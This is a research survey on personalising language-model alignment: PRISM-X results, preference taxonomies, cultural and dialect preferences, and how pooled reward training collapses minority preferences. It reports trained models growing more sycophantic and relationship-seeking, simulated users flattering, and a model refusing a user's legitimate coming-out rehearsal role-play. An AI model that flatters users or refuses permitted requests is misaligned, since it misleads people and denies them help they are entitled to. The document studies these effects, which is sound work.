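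Nearly two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, for *PRISM-X*. Each person held four conversations, three on the original themes and one on emotional wellbeing. In each conversation, they talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model further trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third was also trained on the individual user's ratings. The fourth was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that was given a written description of the user.

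### Six axes from users' own instructions

To find recurring wishes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 turn each participant's written instructions into axes with two opposite ends. They converted the axes into embeddings, used an algorithm to sort these into six groups, and had GPT-5.4 name the groups.

| Axis | The two ends | Coverage by the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Short and direct, or elaborate and exploratory | Covered: verbosity in HelpSteer2, informativeness in *Personalized Soups* |
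| Factual reliability | Accurate and evidence-based, or speculative | Covered: truthfulness in UltraFeedback, correctness in HelpSteer2 |
| Civility | Courteous, or blunt and dismissive | Covered: "polite" in the Multifaceted Collection |
| Neutrality | Balanced, or willing to take sides | Part: "diversity" in the Chatbot Arena categories |
| Content restriction | Firm safeguards, or few limits | Part: safety and harmlessness, but only as things to increase |
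| Human warmth | Friendly and humanlike, or distant and machine-like | Part: friendly or unfriendly style in *Personalized Soups* |

The algorithm formed six groups because the researchers set that number. When they grouped single topics instead, they set it to 20, and the groups included avoiding profanity, citing good sources and admitting uncertainty.

An axis also doesn't show how many people stand at each end. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted supporters and opponents in the original 1,500 sets of instructions for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). One of the researchers labelled every set using a scheme of about 50 values, based largely on Schwartz's theory. A second person independently labelled a tenth of them, and the two had moderate agreement beyond chance (0.49).

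| Wish | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapt to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Seem human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Apply content safeguards | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Build a relationship with the user | 43 | 2 | 15 |
| Protect privacy | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Try to influence the user, or show bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only wish that close to half of the participants mentioned, and nobody asked for less of it. Factual reliability is therefore more a shared standard than a matter of taste. But participants differed in what they counted as reliable. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted material from all sides to judge for themselves, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. The lists include truthfulness, but a single score for it can't distinguish these wishes.

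People disagreed more directly about safeguards. Some supporters wanted warnings before violent or sexual material. Opponents raised concerns about censorship, and several people with mixed views wanted warnings they could override. One participant had asked a model to play a transphobic parent so they could rehearse coming out, but the model refused. Most lists treat more safety as better, so they have no category for this person's complaint. A developer might still keep treating safety this way because the reward model trained on LMArena's choices favoured answering harmful requests.

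The lists also poorly cover the wish for a model not to influence its user. The 265 opponents, about 18% of participants, included people who wanted an impartial model and people who wanted to "make their own decision". Neither of the two answers about the job offer would satisfy them, because one tells the writer to go and the other leans towards staying. They would presumably prefer an answer that sets out what the writer and the parents would lose with each choice. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the 25 labels that Kim and colleagues used have no entry for this preference.

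The counts almost certainly understate how many people hold each wish. Participants wrote about 40 words each, and some probably left out qualities they took for granted. Only five asked for anything the researchers classed as devout, and only one for honouring elders. But the question was about how a model should behave, so the answers are weak evidence of participants' own faith or sense of duty. The labelling scheme also left out brevity and language style.

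### What people reward

The PRISM-X models make it possible to test how much an individual's own ratings add to everyone else's. For the individual version, the researchers gave each user an embedding e that enters the model ahead of the user's message, in place of a written description:

e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_KV_K

All users share the components V, but each person has their own weights w. Training adjusts V, w and the language model together to make each person's preferred answers more likely. Someone who has given few ratings can therefore still benefit from patterns in other people's ratings.

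| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Average rating, compared with the standard model | Hypothetical weekly price, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Standard | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings. Individual training added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and when participants ranked the models after the whole conversation, the two trained models ranked too closely to tell apart. The model that used written descriptions did poorly mostly because its answers were shorter, and the researchers caution that larger models with better instructions would probably make better use of a description.

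The margin may be small because people mostly want the same things. Kirk and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the pooled model was already partly personalised because it had learned which answers suit which topics. Individual training may also have learned little because the PRISM answers it used were short and differed too little in values. The result is therefore weak evidence against longer lists of preferences.

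Training also strengthened some qualities that few participants had requested. GPT-5.4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, such as acting like a friend or claiming shared experiences. With length and other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 2.3 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy, 1.1 points higher for each point of relationship-seeking, and 4.9 points higher for each point of concrete, tailored content. The researchers worry that sycophancy and relationship-seeking may harm users in the long run, but the experiment lasted less than an hour, which is too short to test this.

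People's choices can conflict even with the wish they express most often, which is for the truth. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of these contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most errors. People who want the truth can fail to recognise it, so a dataset of their choices may record a preference for confident errors that they would reject.

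Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) also analyzed PRISM, in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, to test which qualities that help people talk across disagreements predicted the ratings in 7,960 conversations. They used a Google classifier to estimate the probability that each answer showed traits such as compassion, curiosity or personal storytelling. The best predictor was a combined measure of reasoning and nuance. The paper states that a rise of 0.1 on this measure increases an answer's odds of getting the top rating by 18%, but that figure is just a tenth of the increase for a rise from 0 to 1. The paper's coefficient, 1.036, implies an increase of about 11% (e^(0.1 × 1.036) ≈ 1.11).

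Answers that told a personal story did worse, possibly because a model has no life to draw stories from, although the analysis doesn't test the reason. People over 45 minded such stories less than younger people. Participants who thought a model should reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and more to curiosity, which here means trying to clarify or asking follow-up questions. The lists partly cover reasoning through entries such as depth, but neither HelpSteer2 nor Kim and colleagues' labels include asking the user questions or telling personal stories.

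Toxic answers got lower ratings on average, but they were more likely to win in conversations about controversial subjects. Most preference datasets record only which answer won each comparison, so a reward model trained on them would reflect the toxic answers' higher chance of winning on those subjects but not their lower average ratings.

### Where simulated users went wrong

Many of the datasets described so far use a language model to play the user. PRISM-X tested this practice by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, written instructions and description of their values, then having it repeat the experiment.

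For the group as a whole, the simulation worked well. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it put the four models in the same overall order as people did. It was much less accurate about individuals:

| Who ranked the models | Same favourite as the participant | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | about 61% |
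| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

Guessing would give 25% in the first column of figures and 50% in the second. The last row compares each participant's ranking with their own ratings from the same session. It is a realistic ceiling because people aren't perfectly consistent.

GPT-4o also behaved unlike the people it was imitating. Its messages averaged 3.4 on the ten-point scale for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for participants, and often repeated details of the profile word for word. It raised general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real users brought up abortion, immigration to Britain or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model shown as best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, although their order was random.

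Developers who use simulated users to choose between models may therefore get the right answer on average, but they will miss much of what different people want, including many of the subjects on which people's values conflict. The test used simple prompts and a model from 2024, and the researchers expect that better simulators already exist.

### A tool or a companion?

What counts as a good relationship with an AI system seems to depend partly on culture. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each person read about one imaginary future system, such as an AI that manages a home or a factory, then rated the importance of controlling it and of feeling connected to it. On five-point scales, the Chinese respondents rated control 0.49 points lower than the European Americans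 did, and connection 1.20 points higher. Respondents also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. These are the shares who chose the more active or humanlike option in six of the pairs:

| The ideal AI … | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
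| has spontaneity | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| behaves differently across situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |
| interacts on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The researchers attribute the differences to how each culture views the self. In their account, European Americans tend to see a person as separate from the environment and acting on it, people in China tend to see the two as connected, and African American culture combines both views. The gaps are large, but the Chinese respondents were about nine years younger than the European Americans on average, and more of them were men. Choices about an imaginary system may also differ from people's reactions to a real one.

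In the first study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language, on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer a more humanlike AI. In PRISM, only 9% asked for a humanlike model and 5% rejected one. Much of the difference must come from the method, because the 2025 study asked everyone directly, while people answering PRISM's open question mentioned only what came to mind.

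The second study varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people in six countries. Some versions had a human name, emojis and uneven response times, some showed empathy and asked friendly questions, and others had both sets of features or neither. People wrote more to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one, but they didn't trust it more in a game where they could entrust it with points. Reactions also varied by country. Brazilians who got humanlike versions were more inclined to use the AI again and to see it as a friend, while Japanese participants who got the name and emojis without the added empathy were less inclined to do either.

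The Japanese result is hard to explain by a simple contrast between East Asian and Western cultures, since Japan might then be expected to resemble China. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. *CompanionSim* (2026) found no significant difference between four countries in how people reacted to companion-like behaviour, although people in some countries gave higher ratings whatever the AI did. A user's country is therefore an unreliable guide to how humanlike they want a model to be.

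The lists partly cover how users want an AI to present itself and how independent they want it to be. *Personalized Soups* includes a friendly manner and EVALUESTEER varies warmth, but an AI can give a warm answer whether it presents itself as a tool or as a companion. AlignX includes a need for autonomy, but this describes the user's wish for their own independence, not for the AI's.

### Being understood in a dialect, and being answered in one

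Dialect speakers often want a system to understand their dialect without answering in it. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. For voice assistants, 71% thought it would be useful if the system understood their dialect, but only 48% thought answers in dialect would be useful. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Some respondents worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong. The researchers recruited partly through social media and heritage societies, and about a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect. These activists were keener on written answers in dialect, so interest among dialect speakers in general is probably lower.

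Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans when a model should use African American English. For each of seven settings, participants could choose always, never, automatic adaptation to the user, a switch the user controls, or no preference. They tended to want mainstream English for email and accepted automatic adaptation more often in text messages. In most settings, the most common answers were mainstream English or a user-controlled switch. Their caution doesn't seem to be a reaction to poor imitation, because a separate group of 228 Black Americans judged text from three models about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and not mocking.

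Participants in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) gave other reasons. Some speakers of African American English thought a model sounded unserious or improper when it used the dialect. Some queer slang speakers said they didn't need an AI to sound human, although queer slang speakers as a group felt more social presence from the model that used their slang.

In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers, who were linguists where possible, to sort grammatical features of English dialects by who should use them. Depending on the dialect, annotators thought models should avoid up to 90% of the features in a standard reference database. For example, all of them recognised "like" as a filler word in their own dialect, but none wanted a model to use it. These are expert judgements rather than a survey of what speakers want, since there were as few as one to three annotators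 per dialect.

People who speak several languages also want to mix them. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) cites earlier studies in which multilingual users preferred chatbots that could mix languages, but disliked mixing that was unpredictable or ungrammatical.

UltraFeedback's criteria, HelpSteer2's attributes, *Personalized Soups* and Kim and colleagues' 25 labels all omit dialect and choice of language. The closest entries are tones such as "formal" and "familiar", but someone can write formally in Scottish English or casually in standard American English. Adding an entry for dialect would also cover only part of what users want, because these lists describe answers, and many speakers care more about whether the system understands their questions.

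### What a system may know and when it may act

Personalisation requires information about the user, and people have preferences about where it comes from. At the end of PRISM-X, participants rated six sources of information for usefulness, comfort and their own sense of control. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Source | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user has written | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
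| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics, such as age and education | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood or personality | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 36 |

Participants preferred sources that involve asking them. Chat history, which a system with a long memory would use, scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. The participants had agreed to return for a second study of this kind, so they may be unusually comfortable with rating answers.

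The least popular sources cover much of what persona datasets such as AlignX contain, and a system would often have to infer this information. Someone might like the resulting answers and still object to the inference. Neither the six axes nor the lists that only describe answers cover what a system may know about its user. Only 30 of the 1,500 participants had asked for privacy in their written instructions, so a taxonomy based on what people volunteer would probably omit it too.

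There is less evidence on how far users want a system to act without asking. In PRISM, some participants wanted a model to ask clarifying questions, and many of those who opposed influence wanted decisions left to the user, but both wishes are mainly about conversation and advice. The survey by Ge and colleagues is more relevant to action because it described systems that make decisions. Just over a quarter of European Americans and three-quarters of Chinese respondents wanted such a system to have autonomy. But "autonomy" could mean adjusting the heating or accepting a job offer on someone's behalf, and people may want one and not the other. UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and *Personalized Soups* have no entry for initiative. Their entries describe text, which a reader can ignore, but an action may be hard to undo.

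### Do wishes stay the same?

In September 2025, PRISM-X showed participants the instructions they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. Of the 20 topic groups in their instructions, only personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

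This is good evidence that broad wishes last, although it is easy to agree with one's own earlier statement. When the researchers invited changes, 47% of participants made some. Kirk and colleagues call these edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, or roughly 20 words, and the original instructions averaged only about 40 words. Some edits only corrected the wording, while others added exceptions to a rule or made it depend on the situation.

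What users want varies more between situations than it did over the two years. Black Americans in Sandoval and colleagues' survey wanted different language in an email than in a text message. In the study of constructive conversation, the effect of reasoning and nuance, recalculated as before, was about 8% in conversations on any subject, 14% in those about personal values and 16% in those about controversies. Many PRISM participants also wrote conditions into their instructions, for example, that a model should never sound human unless the user asks it to. The question invited them to distinguish between contexts, so fewer might have done so unprompted.

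Few of the lists can record this kind of condition. The formula from Guan and colleagues uses one number per dimension for how much a user likes it, whatever the situation. Using a separate number for each situation would fix this but require more data. Six axes across PRISM's three kinds of conversation would require 18 numbers per person, and the median participant made only 19 comparisons.

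## When does an omission do harm, and when is it justified?

Leaving a dimension out of a dataset does the most harm when people disagree about it, some of them care a great deal, and the data doesn't show who prefers what. Training then combines their differing preferences into a single one for everybody.

### One reward for divided users

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs in which one response gives secular advice and the other gives religious advice. Among the annotators, 55% mildly prefer the secular response and 45% strongly prefer the religious one, and all of them always choose what they prefer. The dataset doesn't record anyone's faith, so the reward model has only the pooled result, a 55% win rate for secular advice. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward that produces this win rate is:

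r(secular) − r(religious) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The reward model is right about the pooled choices. The harm comes when developers train a language model to maximise this reward, because even a gap of 0.20 makes secular advice the highest-reward answer for everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse, in which the model gives the same answer every time and the minority's preference has no effect.

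Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which softens the effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works out the result for two possible answers. Each answer's share after training is proportional to:

(its share before training) × p^(1/β)

Here p is the proportion of people who prefer the answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Common settings raise p to the 10th or 100th power. If the original model gave each kind of advice half the time, the 10th power would turn a 55% majority into 88% of the answers. If the original model gave religious advice only 5% of the time, that share would fall to 0.7%.

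The harm depends on how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose that the preferred advice is worth 1 point to each person with a mild preference and 5 points to each person with a strong one. Pooled training results in secular advice for everyone, which is then worth an average of 0.55 points per person, compared with 2.25 for religious advice for everyone and 2.80 for giving each person the advice they prefer.

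*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the losses also add up across dimensions. If three independent dimensions each split people 55 to 45, a model that follows the majority on each one matches the preferences of only 17% of users on all three.

### Why strength of preference is lost

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's faith in the example above is hidden context, as are an annotator's mood and, in HH-RLHF, whether the worker was judging helpfulness or harm.

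They proved that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. The Borda count comes from a voting rule, and here it is a response's average chance of beating the other responses. With only two responses, the majority's favourite wins. With more, the result can depend on what else is in the dataset. Suppose it also contains a sermon that ignores the user's question:

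| Response | Rank for the 55% | Rank for the 45% | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular advice | 1 | 3 | 55% |
| Religious advice | 2 | 1 | 72.5% |
| Sermon | 3 | 2 | 22.5% |

Religious advice now comes first, although 55% of people still prefer the secular response to the religious one and nobody's opinion of either has changed. The rule can reject an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure.

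Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed why strength of preference has so little effect. The Borda count uses a response's position in each person's ranking instead of the value that person places on it. Someone who values religious advice at 5 points has the same influence as someone who values it at 500 if they rank the responses in the same order.

The data can retain some information about the strength of preferences if people with mild preferences choose less consistently. If the 55% chose secular advice only 73% of the time, and the 45% chose religious advice 99% of the time, religious advice would win about 59% of the pooled choices. But consistency can't exceed 100%, so the data would still not distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) allowed for this kind of inconsistency and compared the average benefit of a trained model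 with the best achievable. In the worst case, the factor by which standard methods fell short was about twice that of a method based on game theory, even without the penalty for departing from the original model. With the penalty, their shortfall could be unlimited.

More comparisons would not solve the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each response from comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reached a similar result and collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better response. Models trained with these judgments did better on benchmarks than models trained on choices alone. But money is an awkward measure, because a poor person may offer little for advice that matters greatly to them.

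Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most of the customers have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This spares the majority a small inconvenience, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The company could fix this by telling every student about the grant, which wouldn't require recording anyone's income.

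An omission can also be harmless. The same researchers proved that pooled choices rank responses correctly by average value when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but religious belief does not, because it affects how people judge religious advice far more than how they judge a pasta recipe.

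Developers can detect some hidden context without recording it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, then measured how much of the variation in scores was due to differences between the responses. The figure was 89% for HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and 77% for its harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. A low figure is a sign that something is missing, but somebody still has to read the responses to work out whether it is religion, income or a difference in instructions.

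### What personalised training gains and costs

If a dataset records who made each choice, developers can train a reward model to predict each person's choices separately. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of predicting preferences on three datasets. The first is the data from *Personalized Soups*. The second, Reddit TL;DR, contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the study uses the choices of its five most active annotators. In the third, Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for users.

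| Dataset | Pairs on which at least 30% disagree with the majority | How often a majority vote matches each user |
|---|---|---|
| *Personalized Soups* | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalisation helped most on the *Personalized Soups* data, where users disagreed most. On TL;DR, almost all the methods performed about equally well, so omitting who chose which summary would have made little difference.

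The 33% in the last row is for a single user, for whom the majority's choice was wrong two times out of three. A standard reward model failed this user, while a model trained only on the user's own choices worked well. The method with the best average results learns from everyone's choices and adds an adjustment for each user, but it only partly protected this one. It was up to 6% more accurate overall than separate models, so a developer who looked only at averages would choose it and might not notice that it served this user less well.

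Training a separate model for each person takes a lot of data from that person. Another method needs less because it learns in advance how to adapt to new users. With 30 to 300 choices from a new user, it came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on 100,000 choices. The median PRISM participant provided fewer than 30.

Personalisation also made a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. The model was already good at both, but its scores fell by up to 20% when the team trained it further on single users' choices. The scores stayed stable after training on TL;DR, so further training alone doesn't explain the loss. They measure how well a reward model picks the better of two responses, and a chatbot trained with it might behave somewhat better or worse than the drop suggests.

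The gains would probably be smaller with real people. In two of the three datasets, the users are synthetic and perfectly consistent, and the neglected minority user is a reward model. In PRISM-X, which tested real people, individual training added little to pooled training.

### Whose feedback should developers collect first?

Human feedback is expensive, so many developers have a model guess most people's preferences and pay for human answers only on some comparisons. The guesses are worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a rule for deciding which comparison to pay for next. Its priority is roughly proportional to:

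s × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Here s is the estimated error in the model's guess, w is a weight the developer gives to the person, U is the current accuracy of that person's labels on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is a small constant. If ρ is 1, the last factor disappears and only s and w matter. Lowering ρ gives more priority to people whose preferences the data represent badly. With the team's settings of ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, a person with a U of 0.77 gets about 58% more priority than one with a U of 0.87, if s and w are the same for both.

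When the rule chose which 20% of the comparisons got accurate labels, the trained model improved 75–86% as much as it would have with accurate labels for every comparison. With the best competing method, it improved 50–59% as much. These percentages make the benefit look larger than it was. The two methods differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, which implies that labeling every comparison accurately would have improved the score by only about one or two points.

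Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people, with ρ at 1, raised the accuracy of their labels by 9 to 10 points. But it used more than a third of the budget and left everyone else with less accurate labels, including the people whom the data already represented worst. In the two regions where the team checked the trained models, changing who got priority changed each accuracy measure by at most 0.13 points. Fairer data collection may therefore improve fairness much less in the finished model than in the labels.

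In the training experiments, the "human" labels were existing synthetic ones that the team revealed when the rule called for them. In a small check, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited a described persona, not the raters themselves. On average, they ranked the model trained using the rule about the same as the one trained on all the labels, but they put the fully labelled model first more often (38% against 27%). The rule also chooses from a fixed set of comparisons, so it can't help someone whose values none of the candidate responses express.

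### The case for leaving items out

A list of every preference would be impossible to use, and the simplest good reason to leave one out is lack of data. Suppose a preference matters to 1% of people and comes up in 2% of their conversations. In a dataset the size of Community Alignment, with about 233,000 comparisons, about 47 would be relevant. Even if the responses in all 47 differed on that preference, the margin of error for a win rate would be about 14 percentage points, so a developer who trained on them would partly be training on chance. This makes the 1% cut-off behind the 21 categories from Chatbot Arena easier to defend.

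Users can still state a preference that is too rare to learn from choices. To serve a user who asks, "Give me advice that fits Jain teaching," developers need a model that can follow the request and a test of whether it does, but they don't need to estimate a weight for the preference. They can also recruit people who hold it. So although lack of data is a good reason not to infer a rare preference, it is a weak reason to leave that preference out of the options and tests.

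Privacy and stereotyping are stronger reasons to omit an attribute. A profile that records someone's religion could leak or lead a model to answer a Catholic as if they opposed divorce. Dong and colleagues warn that personalised systems may also reinforce bias and confine people to their existing opinions. Recording what users want from an answer instead of who they are avoids some of the guesswork, though a request for advice compatible with Islam still reveals a good deal about the user.

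Leaving an attribute out of the data altogether also has a drawback, because nobody can check whether a model serves Muslims badly without knowing which users or testers are Muslim. A reasonable compromise is to leave such attributes out of ordinary users' profiles and collect them from volunteers in a separate study. The developer can then check for such failures without recording every user's religion.

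Developers should perhaps decline to serve some preferences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a model should meet a minimum standard regardless of what its users want, with room for different values above it. It accepts that this rules out many preferences people really have. Flattery is a difficult case because PRISM-X participants tended to reward it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that conversations with an AI system can change what people want. A system that satisfied only expressed preferences could therefore succeed by teaching its users to want what it already provides.

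If annotators choose flattering answers, a reward model will learn to score them highly even if the taxonomy leaves flattery out. Developers need an entry for sycophancy to measure and reduce it, even if they never offer it as a setting. The same is true of other preferences they decide to refuse.

Somebody also has to set the minimum standard, and a developer could use it to exclude views that are merely unfashionable. Many survey respondents, for example, hold traditional views on gender roles. It is easy to defend a rule against helping someone harm their spouse, but much harder to justify refusing to help a couple who both want the husband to earn and the wife to stay at home.

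*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to make these decisions separately for each dimension. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgment to new cases, providing evidence, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. If the dimension is compliance with company policy, designers can overrule annotators and ignore their disagreements. If it is factual accuracy, designers should prefer experts and may treat disagreement as error. Neither approach suits the question of whether grown children should live near their parents. A few dozen contractors have no authority to settle that for everyone else, so Coyne's argument calls for asking a representative group and recording how it divides, at least if the aim is to estimate what the community thinks.

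### Do preferences capture values at all?

A more basic objection is that even a complete list of preferences would not be a list of values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, using the same questions for each. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say which group's values they meant.

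The sample exaggerates how much the field relies on preferences. The team took four influential papers, including the InstructGPT and HH-RLHF papers, and looked at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, starting with the most cited. Papers that cite the founding work on preference training are likely to use preferences. The 2024 cut-off also excludes recent datasets based on values surveys, such as *PLURAL*.

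Some of the answers are also much more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report average agreement between readers of around 85%, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70%. Readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, 75% of the time on whether it defined values, and only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The finding about preferences as a stand-in is therefore among the better supported, at least for the best-known papers of that period.

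Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the substitution loses the reasons from which people construct their preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. Two annotators might both choose the longer answer about the job offer, one because the parents have nobody else nearby and the other because he believes every child owes parents care in person. If a sister then moves in next door to the parents, the first would probably say "go" and the second would still say "stay". Their earlier choices were identical, so a model that learned only from those choices could not predict the difference.

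Adding a dimension for duty to parents does not fully solve this, since both annotators would score high on it. Most taxonomies treat values as weighted features, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. First, applying a value can take reasoning about the situation, because whether an answer is helpful depends on what the person is trying to do. Second, adding up weighted scores assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Someone torn between the job and their parents may not be indifferent between them. If they were, a slightly higher salary would decide it, but it might not. The dataset will still record a choice if the annotator has to make one.

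*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) adds that circumstances can limit what people choose. Someone who has never been able to afford care for their parents may have learned not to want a job far away.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. An AI advising on the job offer might, for example, have to ask who else could look after the parents before recommending anything.

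The best defence of preference data is that it can reduce harm without a theory of values. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) compares preference training with a tradition in political philosophy that tries to correct obvious injustices without first describing a perfectly just society. Annotators can recognise that one answer is crueller than another, and developers can retrain the model and check again. In the version published in 2026, Pattison presents the lack of fixed principles as a strength where people disagree about what is right.

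This defence is a good answer to the complaint that most papers don't define values, and it is convincing for faults that most annotators notice, such as hate speech. It works less well for omissions, because repeating the process does not reveal them. In the example of secular and religious advice, each new round of pooled choices would favour secular advice again, and the developer would see no sign of a problem. Revision would help only if the developer also recorded who was choosing or how much they cared. Those records would still be preference data, so the defence still holds, but it requires better records than most datasets keep.

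The objection about reasons is harder to answer by collecting more data of the same kind. Written explanations like those in Community Alignment help, but they explain past choices and may not apply to a new situation. It is often better to ask the user, as a good human adviser would.

Negotiated standards would still require preference data. PRISM participants disagreed about whether a model should take sides, so the people negotiating a standard for advisers would need to know how many users want a recommendation and how many want only the considerations. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* argues that negotiators can agree on something harmful if enough of them want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore still have to decide which preferences to exclude.
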